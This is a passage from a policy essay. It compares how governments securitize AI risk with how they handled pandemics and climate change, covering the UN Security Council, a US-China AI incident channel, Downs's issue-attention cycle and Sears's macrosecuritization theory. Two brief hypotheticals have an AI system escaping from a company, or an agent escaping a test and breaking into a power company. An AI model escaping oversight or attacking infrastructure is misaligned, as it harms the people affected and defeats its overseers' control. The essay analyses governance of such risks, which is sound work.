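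That advice makes sense for AI in war. An expert group that already monitors sanctions on a country could also record how armed groups there use AI to choose targets. The advice would help much less with loss of control. Climate change could enter the Council's work through Somalia because there was already a UN mission there and a drought to plan for. If an AI system escaped from a company in California, there would be no existing mission or resolution to add it to.

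### A channel and a compact

Two other efforts were under way outside the Council by December 2026. The first came from a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, which began on the day of the September briefing. Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control AI. Three days later, the US and Chinese governments announced an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

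*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The American text refers to "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and the Chinese text to AI. The published wording does not define an incident or require either country to report one. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) notes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered such steps important. In early December it was still unclear whether the November exchange had taken place or whether the channel was available yet.

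A working AI channel would protect people against misunderstandings between governments, though it would not make any model safer. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see a sophisticated attack from the United States and could easily conclude that the American government was behind it. A quick call explaining what had happened, with evidence, might prevent retaliation. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, had a similar purpose, and it did not remove any missiles.

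If the channel works, it will count as a small success under the working definition. So far it is only an agreement to create a measure. The agreement also shows that Washington does not object to all international arrangements on AI, since it accepted this one with its main rival. The arrangement requires no new institution and gives other countries no say in what American companies do.

The other effort is Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on keeping AI under human control. The compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026)), as well as the use of AI for public benefit. At the beginning of December it had no agreed text, and no other government had signed it.

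The G20 normally works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China, Russia and India, so Burnham will face the governments that disagreed at the Security Council. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, the plan has to overcome American reservations, China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable. One advantage of the G20 is that its agreements are political promises with no legal force, so a government that fears binding rules gives up less by signing.

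Burnham also wants international agreement before a dedicated British law on AI, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). There is a case for this order, because one country's rules can do little about models built elsewhere. But Britain could spend 2027 negotiating and end the year with neither a compact nor a law. National governments took the strongest measures against COVID-19 without waiting for the Security Council, and they could do the same with AI.

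By the working definition, the securitization of AI at the Council had not succeeded by early December 2026, but it was too early to say that it had faded, because only ten weeks had passed since the briefing. The Council took six months to get from its first meeting on HIV to a resolution, and 83 days for COVID-19. On climate change, it took more than four years to agree on a single statement. AI was already closer to climate change if counted from July 2023, but still within the six months that HIV took if counted from the first meeting on loss of control.

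### Which conditions made the difference

Awasthi's 2024 comparison of climate change and COVID-19 raises the question of which conditions let one securitization go further than the other. Speed probably explains why governments imposed lockdowns at home, since the virus killed people within weeks. But speed can't be what decides whether the Council acts, because HIV is nearly as slow as climate change by political standards, and it got a resolution in half a year.

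The cost of the proposed measures doesn't explain the difference either. Resolution 1308 called for training and voluntary tests, and the 2021 climate draft called for little more than a report, which would have cost the members almost nothing. Russia and India opposed the draft because, once the Council had treated climate change as a general threat to peace, somebody could later propose measures against the countries that cause it.

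Having another forum for an issue also seems to give governments a respectable reason to keep it out of the Security Council when they already want to. India could argue that climate change belonged in the UN climate talks without denying the danger. But the Council still passed resolutions on HIV, Ebola and COVID-19, even though health had its own forum, the WHO. Governments that oppose Council action on AI could likewise point to the General Assembly, which now has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance.

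The clearest difference between the cases is who would have to change their behaviour. In 2000 the burden fell on the UN's peacekeeping missions, and in 2020 on armed groups in other countries' wars. Limiting climate change would have required changes from the permanent members themselves, because all five had economies that ran on fossil fuels and Russia depended heavily on exporting them. Resolution 1540 fits the same pattern. It imposed binding duties on every country to disarm terrorists, but did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear weapons.

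The United States and China have the leading AI companies and hold vetoes on the Security Council, so either can block a resolution that would restrain those companies. Their rivalry makes agreement harder still. In 2020 it delayed a resolution on COVID-19 for months because they disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization, and a resolution on AI would concern a technology they are competing to lead.

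This explanation rests on a few cases, and some facts don't fit it well. India had no veto and an obvious interest in avoiding climate disasters, yet it voted with Russia. A permanent member's position can also change with its government, as the United States' position on AI did between December 2024 and September 2025. But the explanation leads to a prediction that events could disprove. If the Council ever adopts binding measures on AI, they will probably resemble Resolution 1540 and target terrorists and criminals who use AI to make weapons. A resolution limiting what OpenAI, Anthropic or their Chinese competitors may build is much less likely, although loss of control, the danger France called the meeting to discuss, would most probably begin inside one of those companies.

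## When securitization fades

Governments have treated pandemics and climate change as security threats for much longer than they have AI, so we can learn more from those two cases about how securitization fades. Fading is easy to confuse with two better outcomes.

Fading differs from the deliberate desecuritization of a danger that has passed or shrunk, and from absorption, in which the emergency becomes the routine work of an agency with staff and a budget. Politicians may stop mentioning the danger in all three cases. If nobody in the island republic's parliament has mentioned the cable for five years, the issue has been absorbed if a repair ship is waiting in the harbour with a full crew, but it has faded if the government has sold the ship.

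The end of emergency measures against COVID-19 was mostly desecuritization. England dropped its last domestic legal restrictions in February 2022, and the WHO ended its international emergency in May 2023. By then most people had some immunity, and the virus killed a far smaller share of those it infected. But the danger of a *new* pandemic remained, so a lapse in protection against the next one would be a fade. In 2021, Marco Marani and colleagues used four centuries of epidemic records to estimate the chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 2% in any year, or about 18% over a decade.

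### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public interest fades is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. He thought that most American domestic "crises" reflected swings in attention more than changes in the problems themselves, and he divided the swing into five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. In the second stage, a dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public alarmed but optimistic that society can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the cause. Drivers produce smog, for example, but they like their cars. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening,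 and many get bored. By then, another problem has usually begun to alarm the public. In the last stage, the original problem stays in the background, with occasional bursts of interest.

Downs thought that a problem gets more attention on average after the alarm fades than it did before its discovery, because the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm usually survive it.

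Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) checked this against 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. In the five policy areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Environmental policy, Downs's own example, peaked too late to be included. They also admit that a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does. Still, the result is a reason to compare today's protection with the level before the alarm as well as with the peak.

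Downs expected the issue-attention cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, have causes that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are no longer exciting. COVID-19 did not meet the first condition in 2020, because lockdowns affected nearly everyone, but preparing for the next pandemic does, because that pandemic is not yet hurting anyone.

### Panic and neglect

Health experts call the pandemic version of this cycle "panic and neglect". *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia* describes it as emergency surges in health funding that quickly disappear. The figures below, from *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, show foreign aid to help poorer countries prepare for and respond to outbreaks. They exclude the much larger sums that donors gave specifically for COVID-19.

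| Year | Aid for pandemic preparedness | Point in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $180 million | Before the West African Ebola epidemic |
| 2015 | $1,010 million | During the epidemic |
| 2017 | $480 million | After it |
| 2019 | $477 million | Before COVID-19 |
| 2020 | $1,050 million | First year of COVID-19 |
| 2021 | $787 million (preliminary) | Second year of COVID-19 |

The first three figures come from an earlier study and may not be strictly comparable with the rest. Funding remained higher after each surge than it had been before, as Downs would expect. But the second decline began early. Preparedness aid fell by a quarter in 2021, when COVID-19 killed more people than in 2020. An expert panel set up by the G20 had asked donors for an extra $15 billion a year, and the 2021 total was about 5% of that. Over the two years, donors spent about twenty times as much on responding to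 COVID-19 as on preparing for outbreaks in general.

For later years, the best figures cover all health aid, including malaria treatment and childhood vaccines. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) found that this aid fell from $80.3 billion in 2021 to $49.6 billion in 2024. It estimated a further fall to $38.4 billion in 2025, about the 2009 level, largely because of American cuts. The OECD's *latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects another fall in 2026 in the health aid that governments give directly. Investment in developing tests, treatments and vaccines for pandemic threats was also still falling in 2024, according to *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026).

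Another danger had replaced disease, much as Downs describes. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on the day England's last Covid restrictions ended. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) reports that leading donors justified their cuts by citing the need for more defence spending during the war.

However, funding is an imperfect measure of protection. Moodie, Gerami and D'Alessandra note in *Rethinking Health Security After COVID-19* (2021) that an index published shortly before the pandemic ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered very high death tolls. Some of the lost funding may have provided less protection than donors hoped.

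The speed of a response is more direct evidence. The WHO declared mpox, a viral disease, an international emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. Vaccines against it took almost two years to reach the affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). The report concludes that the world is not safer from pandemics. The board, whose mandate ends this year, wants a permanent independent body to track the risk.

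Alarm returned in 2026 during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Health Policy Watch reported 608 confirmed cases and 102 deaths, and an open letter from the board and other experts calling for "an end to the cycle of panic and neglect".

Moodie and her colleagues had recommended breaking the cycle by no longer treating disease as a security matter and instead paying for ordinary health care, education and clean water. They accepted that talk of security raises money, but thought it directed the money towards outside threats and away from the conditions that make outbreaks so deadly. Their proposal is a good example of deliberate desecuritization. Governments carried out only half of it, since the emergency ended but ordinary health aid then fell as well.

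### What the public tired of first

Support for leaders faded faster than support for restrictions. In YouGov's polls, 66% of Britons thought Boris Johnson was doing well as prime minister in April 2020, but only about 35% did by October. Yet 93% had backed the first lockdown in March, 72% backed the second in November, and 85% backed the third in January 2021, when hospitals were filling up again. People seem to have judged each lockdown by the danger at the time, even after losing confidence in Johnson.

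People were better at keeping up the less demanding precautions. Anna Petherick and colleagues studied surveys of more than 200,000 people in 14 countries and found that people gradually wore masks more but kept slightly less distance from one another. This fits Downs's third stage, since staying away from friends is a much greater sacrifice than wearing a mask. The findings also suggest that governments had more time than they feared before the public rebelled, and that "pandemic fatigue" is a weak explanation for what donors did in 2021.

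### An agreement nobody can sign yet

The WHO's member countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it had not taken effect by December 2026. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

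The annex is meant to set the terms under which a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026. On 1 May the WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time, and in June its director-general signed an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), urging them to finish what the world had started. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September round, countries still disagreed about which pathogens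 to cover, which laboratories and databases to use, and whom an advisory group should report to. Health Policy Watch's *Mandates or Markets?* describes a wider split, in which poorer countries want binding rules on access and Western governments prefer financial schemes that quickly raise money in a crisis. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

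It is too early to call this a fade. Diplomats were still negotiating the agreement in November, nearly seven years after the outbreak began, which is some evidence of absorption. But if another pandemic starts before they finish, the agreement won't protect anyone from it.

The American withdrawal from the WHO is a clearer loss. Donald Trump first gave notice in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump ordered the withdrawal again on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) notes that Argentina soon followed and that the United States also refused to sign the Pandemic Agreement. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) points out that the United States had long been the leading funder of global health security. China promised the WHO an extra $500 million, which will replace some of the money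 but not the American government's scientists or data.

Trump's order withdrawing the United States from the WHO cited its handling of COVID-19, so the pandemic was still on his mind. Protection lapsed because his government turned against the institution that provided it, not because of the gradual loss of interest that Downs described. Campaigners may be able to restore lost interest by reminding people of the danger, but reminders won't win over a government that thinks the institution itself is the problem.

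### Climate change disappears from American documents

Climate change went through a similar reversal in the United States. In January 2021, Biden ordered officials to put it at the centre of foreign policy and national security. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment, which had covered it for more than a decade. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 went further, rejecting climate change and net zero as "ideologies" that themselves threaten the United States.

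Some of the protection survived the deletion of the words. That March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove climate change from its mission statements and plans, but his memo allowed staff to assess weather risks and strengthen military bases. The Pentagon also cancelled 91 social science studies, including some on climate. Without such research, engineers can still design bases to withstand the kinds of storms seen in the past, but planners will know less about which countries a warmer climate may destabilise.

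Other governments kept planning for environmental risks. Germany published a national climate risk assessment in February 2025, to which its foreign intelligence service contributed. In January 2026, Britain published an assessment of ecosystem collapse as a national security threat. NATO's main strategy document still calls climate change "a defining challenge of our time", but the alliance's 2025 summit declaration did not mention it. A count of mentions would therefore depend on which NATO documents were included.

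Trump's 2017 strategy had also dropped climate change from the list of threats, and Biden restored it. The American record looks more like a series of reversals that follow elections than Downs's single rise and decline. Climatization at the Security Council may last longer because it is spread over many small decisions.

Securitization can also fade while people keep talking about the danger. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, ask why attempts to securitize nuclear weapons and climate change on behalf of humanity have never succeeded. They argue that calling something a threat to humanity's survival implies that humanity's time could run out, while modern politics, especially the system of sovereign states, assumes an endless future. Anyone who follows the warning to its conclusion therefore challenges that system. Policymakers avoid this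 conflict by "eternalizing" the threat, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

The two researchers trace this through the debates on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. The idea also helps explain what happened in climate policy afterwards. Governments have met at a UN climate conference almost every year since 1995, and each meeting ends with plans for the next. Governments still recognize the danger, but they now treat it as a permanent agenda item.

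This is a plausible account of how officials come to accept a threat, but because all the cases failed, they can't show whether eternalizing caused the failures. Governments may have wanted to keep their bombs and oil, and justified this to themselves afterwards. To an outside observer, eternalizing also resembles absorption. They differ in whether the routine work reduces the danger. Climate talks have reduced it somewhat, since projections of future warming are lower than they were before the 2015 Paris Agreement.

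### From AI safety to AI impact

The international AI summits changed their names as their emphasis moved.

| Summit | Name | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU warned of possible "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks and to stop if they could not keep within them |
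| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration mainly about spreading AI's benefits |

The American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. Countries with few AI companies had their own reasons to welcome the shift from safety to opportunity, since many of them worried more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. The wider agenda brought in more governments, but they agreed on less about catastrophic risk.

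Meanwhile, much of the work that began at Bletchley continued, and AI risk showed signs of being absorbed into routine policy. The scientific reports chaired by Yoshua Bengio kept appearing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, but both continued to test models. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

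Promises to pause did worse. Since 2023, Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker one and regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The reports are useful, and one company's pause might well have achieved little. But the old promise mattered because it did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it when keeping it began to seem like a large sacrifice, which is very close to Downs's third stage.

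The European Union's delay was a milder retreat. *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which had been due that August, to December 2027 and August 2028. Officials argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The postponed rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which are more relevant to loss of control, had begun in August 2025. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images. So the delay weakened protection against some harms from AI, but it is weak evidence that Europe had lost interest in catastrophic ones.

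Attention came back strongly within six months of the Delhi summit in February. The incidents of summer 2026 led to bills in Congress, the Security Council's September briefing and Britain's proposed compact. It would have been premature to conclude after the summit that AI risk had faded.

Attention to AI risk has peaked twice, in 2023 and in late 2026, so the record doesn't show a single decline. The second peak looks higher, at least judging by leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly. More peaks may well follow. Downs expected interest in a problem to die once it stopped being exciting, and AI keeps producing new events, whereas years can pass between pandemics.

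Governments' ability to find out about AI has also grown from one peak to the next. No country had a public institute for testing the most advanced models before 2023, and several of the countries that then created one kept it through the quiet period. That matches the pattern Peters and Hogwood found. But commitments to halt or limit development have not grown in the same way, and were strongest on paper in Seoul in 2024. Two peaks and one quiet period are weak evidence for any trend, and only another quiet period will show which of the measures from late 2026 survive.

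Even maintaining current protections may not be enough for AI. The yearly chance of a severe pandemic changes slowly, so a country that keeps the same laboratories and stockpiles stays roughly as safe as it was. But an AI institute that keeps the same staff and powers will fall behind if models grow more capable every few months.

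## When securitization misfires

Governments can also stick with a measure that was wrong from the start. A securitizing move misfires if the measures protect the wrong thing, if officials use emergency powers for other purposes, or if the measures make the danger worse. In the island republic, a backup line for the defence ministry alone would protect the wrong thing, because the hospitals would still depend on the old cable. The navy would abuse its new power if it boarded the opposition leader's yacht. And patrols meant to protect the cable could break it if a boat dropped anchor on it.

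By early 2021, rich countries with about 16% of the world's people had bought more than half of the COVID-19 vaccine doses on order, which left the virus freer to spread and mutate elsewhere. When politicians treat people displaced by climate change as the threat, as Boris Johnson did at the Security Council, they protect a border without addressing the warming.

*Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* identifies a stranger version of the same mistake, in which climate policy is treated as the threat and a way of life that depends on fossil fuels as the thing to protect. The American security strategy of December 2025 fits this description closely because it presents net zero as an ideology that threatens the United States.

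Some measures increase the danger by changing how people behave. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many governments banned travellers from southern Africa. The variant had already spread to other continents, and the bans gave every government a reason to report the next one more slowly. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* gives a possible climate example. Governments could cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, and might then feel able to keep burning fossil fuels. If a war or pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar.

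### Emergency powers in Britain and Thailand

Abuse is easiest to study in the pandemic, because so many governments took new powers at about the same time. In *Same difference?*, Magcamit and Chinudomsub compare Britain and Thailand. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave Britain 93 points out of 100 in 2023 and Thailand 30. Magcamit and Chinudomsub argue that both governments nevertheless practised "monopolistic securitization", in which the state tries to take complete control of how people understand a threat and leaves them little chance to debate the measures. They conclude that the two responses differed only in scale, and that the public in both countries gradually regained a say.

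In Britain, ministers imposed the first lockdown by regulation, and MPs did not vote on the rules until 4 May 2020, almost six weeks later. Parliament had passed a separate Coronavirus Act in under a week, and police misunderstood it. Prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under the Act in its first year and found that every one was a mistake. Thailand's government declared a state of emergency in March 2020, kept it until the end of September 2022, and prosecuted well over a thousand people under the emergency decree, many of them for joining anti-government protests.

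These two records seem to differ in more than scale. British police misapplied a hastily made law, and other officials caught the mistakes. The Thai government used a health emergency against its opponents for more than two years, although its ban on gatherings may also have slowed the virus a little.

The idea of a state monopoly also fits British public opinion poorly. *COVID-19 and the Limits of Critical Security Theory* (Holland and Jarvis, 2024) points out that more than half of the population wanted more emergency measures than the government was introducing, so ministers had to keep up with the public. But the measures still needed scrutiny, because people who told a pollster that they wanted a lockdown had not read the regulations, and checking them was Parliament's job.

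Amanda Edgell and colleagues, whose work Magcamit and Chinudomsub build on, checked 144 countries between March and December 2020 for violations of democratic standards, such as emergency powers with no time limit. Most countries had committed some violation, and autocracies did so more often. The severity of the violations had no systematic relation to the number of COVID-19 deaths a country reported, which weakens the argument that such abuses are necessary for safety. A study of 186 countries by Alexander Schmotz and Oisín Tansey found that autocracies were also no quicker than democracies to restrict people's lives.

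These results are evidence against the idea that abuse makes people safer, but they are not decisive. Governments that faced worse outbreaks may have reacted more harshly, and secretive governments may have reported fewer of their deaths. Either could hide a benefit. The results are also weak evidence about lockdowns themselves, since a government can close restaurants by law for a fixed period without violating any democratic standard.

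Emergency powers over AI would carry a similar risk. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, the government could order a shutdown to stop a dangerous agent, or to punish a company that had angered officials. A short time limit and prompt court review would make punitive shutdowns harder, and would barely hinder a response to a real danger.

### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, gave the fullest account of why governments so often protect their own state when humanity is in danger. In his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he asked why states do so little to protect humanity when they will do almost anything to survive.

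In his definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. Because no world government can speak or act for humanity, the decision falls to the great powers. Within each of them, people frame the danger in two competing ways. One is the humanity framing, in which a technology or process threatens everyone and the remedy is mutual restraint, and the other is the national framing, in which a rival threatens the country and the remedy is strength. The great powers may be able to agree on extraordinary measures if the humanity framing prevails among them, but if the national framing prevails, they fear each other more than the common danger.

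Sears thought that three variables decide the contest: the stability of the distribution of power between countries, the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade the government, and political leaders' beliefs about the threats they face. He studied the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the agreement to ban biological weapons, and AI. The table applies his variables to the history of each case.

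| | Atomic energy, 1942–46 | Biological weapons, 1968–72 | AI, since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of power | Unsettled: only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was hurrying to build one | Fairly stable: each superpower could already destroy the other | Changing: China is challenging the American lead |
| Domestic groups | Scientists who wanted international control lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the bomb | Scientists campaigned for a ban, and few American generals valued the weapons | Many researchers warn of catastrophe, but companies and defence agencies gain from a race |
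| Leaders' beliefs | Truman was half persuaded of the need for control, and Stalin was not | Nixon thought nuclear weapons were deterrent enough | Most leaders see AI as a source of national power |
| Result | No international control | A treaty banning the weapons | No agreement to restrain the technology |

The atomic case shows how two reasonable national demands can block a measure that would protect everyone. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, since it would otherwise have had to stop its own programme while its rival stayed armed. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

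The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on biological weapons. Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly broke it. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, Belfield (2023) asks whether the convention should count as a success when the Soviets went on to launch the largest biological weapons programme ever. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

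This is a serious objection to Sears's theory. At best, the theory predicts when great powers will say they agree, and the convention had no inspectors to check whether they meant it. By our working definition, the treaty was both a success and a misfire. The United States destroyed its stocks, which made everyone somewhat safer, but countries that trusted the treaty were less prepared for the Soviet weapons. An AI agreement without inspections could fail in the same way, and software is easier to hide than an anthrax fermenter.

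The theory also risks being circular. If the only evidence that the national framing had won were that the great powers failed to agree, the framing could not explain the failure. The three variables are meant to avoid this, because an observer can assess them before knowing the result. But they are loose, and with only three cases it is easy to fit them to the facts afterwards. Belfield adds that Sears left out what looks like an excellent example of consensus, the limits the superpowers accepted on anti-ballistic missiles.

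Even so, Sears's account has an advantage over that of Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who studied only failures and blame them on states' assumption of an endless future. Sears compared failures with successes. According to Belfield, the issues on which Sears thought the great powers had agreed to act included nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter. States assumed an endless future in those cases too, so that assumption can't be enough to prevent agreement.

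Speaking for humanity also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilization, but a government could easily abuse such surveillance. Sears saw the problem himself, and Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

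### How governments write about AI

If Sears is right, how governments frame AI matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in their 25 American texts with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. The sharpest contrast is between President Biden's executive order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.7% of the codes in the commission's report and 1.6% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.3% in the report and 20.3% in the order. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

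The commission's mandate explains part of the contrast, but the same government still held both views within a few years. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the difference depended on who was president, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term. They found the evidence inconclusive because one of Trump's executive orders treated AI mainly as a risk to manage.

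Most of the scientific bodies framed AI as a threat to humanity, a framing that can come with fairly ordinary requests. The leading researchers who met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for international governance in their statements without demanding emergency powers.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's government treated AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its AI plans. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the ruling party's concern for its own security also contributed. Zeng warns that the approach could become inward-looking and nationalistic, and seriously harm the industry it was meant to promote.

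Governments may also mean different things when they call for AI safety. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 to measure which words tend to occur within fifteen words of each other. The score for two words *x* and *y* is ln[*p*(*x*,*y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] divided by −ln *p*(*x*,*y*), where *p* is the share of fifteen-word stretches that contain the word or the pair. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they never occur apart.

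In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health" (0.52), as in the rules for machinery or medical devices. In the American texts it was closest to "robustness" (0.38). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments share a vocabulary but regulate different things.

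Guo and Zhang's own counts make the American result look fragile. Each occurrence of a word falls into fifteen overlapping stretches of text, and "robustness" fell into exactly fifteen, so it seems to occur only once in the American texts, right beside "safety". The European result is much firmer, since "health" shared 715 stretches with "safety". They also go too far in claiming that the three cannot be competing over a single asset, because the United States and China plainly want the same chips and engineers.

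The warning about vocabulary is still useful because the two governments could agree to keep AI "safe" and mean different things by it. Washington could be satisfied if models worked reliably, and Beijing if their output didn't upset public order, without either doing anything about loss of control. They have already left "incident" undefined in the channel for AI incidents they announced in September.

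### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 show how quickly Sears's third variable, the beliefs of leaders, can change. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

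In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

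In two months, Trump had moved from denying the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it. But concern about China still limited what he would accept, and the official in charge came from the intelligence agencies. He had moved towards the national framing, while the humanity framing, which the heads of two American AI companies had put to the Security Council in September, was mostly absent. By early December the shift had produced a task force but no binding rules, so it is too early to say whether it will misfire.

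### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

The best-known case for the national framing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI to automate AI research and soon afterwards to produce superintelligence, which he thinks would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He therefore argues that the United States must get there first, through a government-led project with tight security against Chinese spies. He also takes the danger of losing control seriously, and thinks a comfortable lead would give a country time to work on safety that it would not have in a close race.

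Critics who draw on Sears think the essay helps to create the race it describes. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also class the essay as national securitization, in which the "free world" is to be protected and the United States represents it.

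The critics also object that Aschenbrenner's reasoning is circular. He rejects a pause in AI development because the United States has to win the race, but the race seems unavoidable largely because he has ruled out a pause. He might answer that a pause would need China's agreement and a way to verify compliance, a fair point that the essay doesn't develop. His own forecasts make a pause look more feasible than he allows. If superintelligence needs a vast and expensive national effort, few countries could attempt it, and other governments would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

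His plan could also start a war. A rival that expected superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. And a government might never feel far enough ahead to slow down. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

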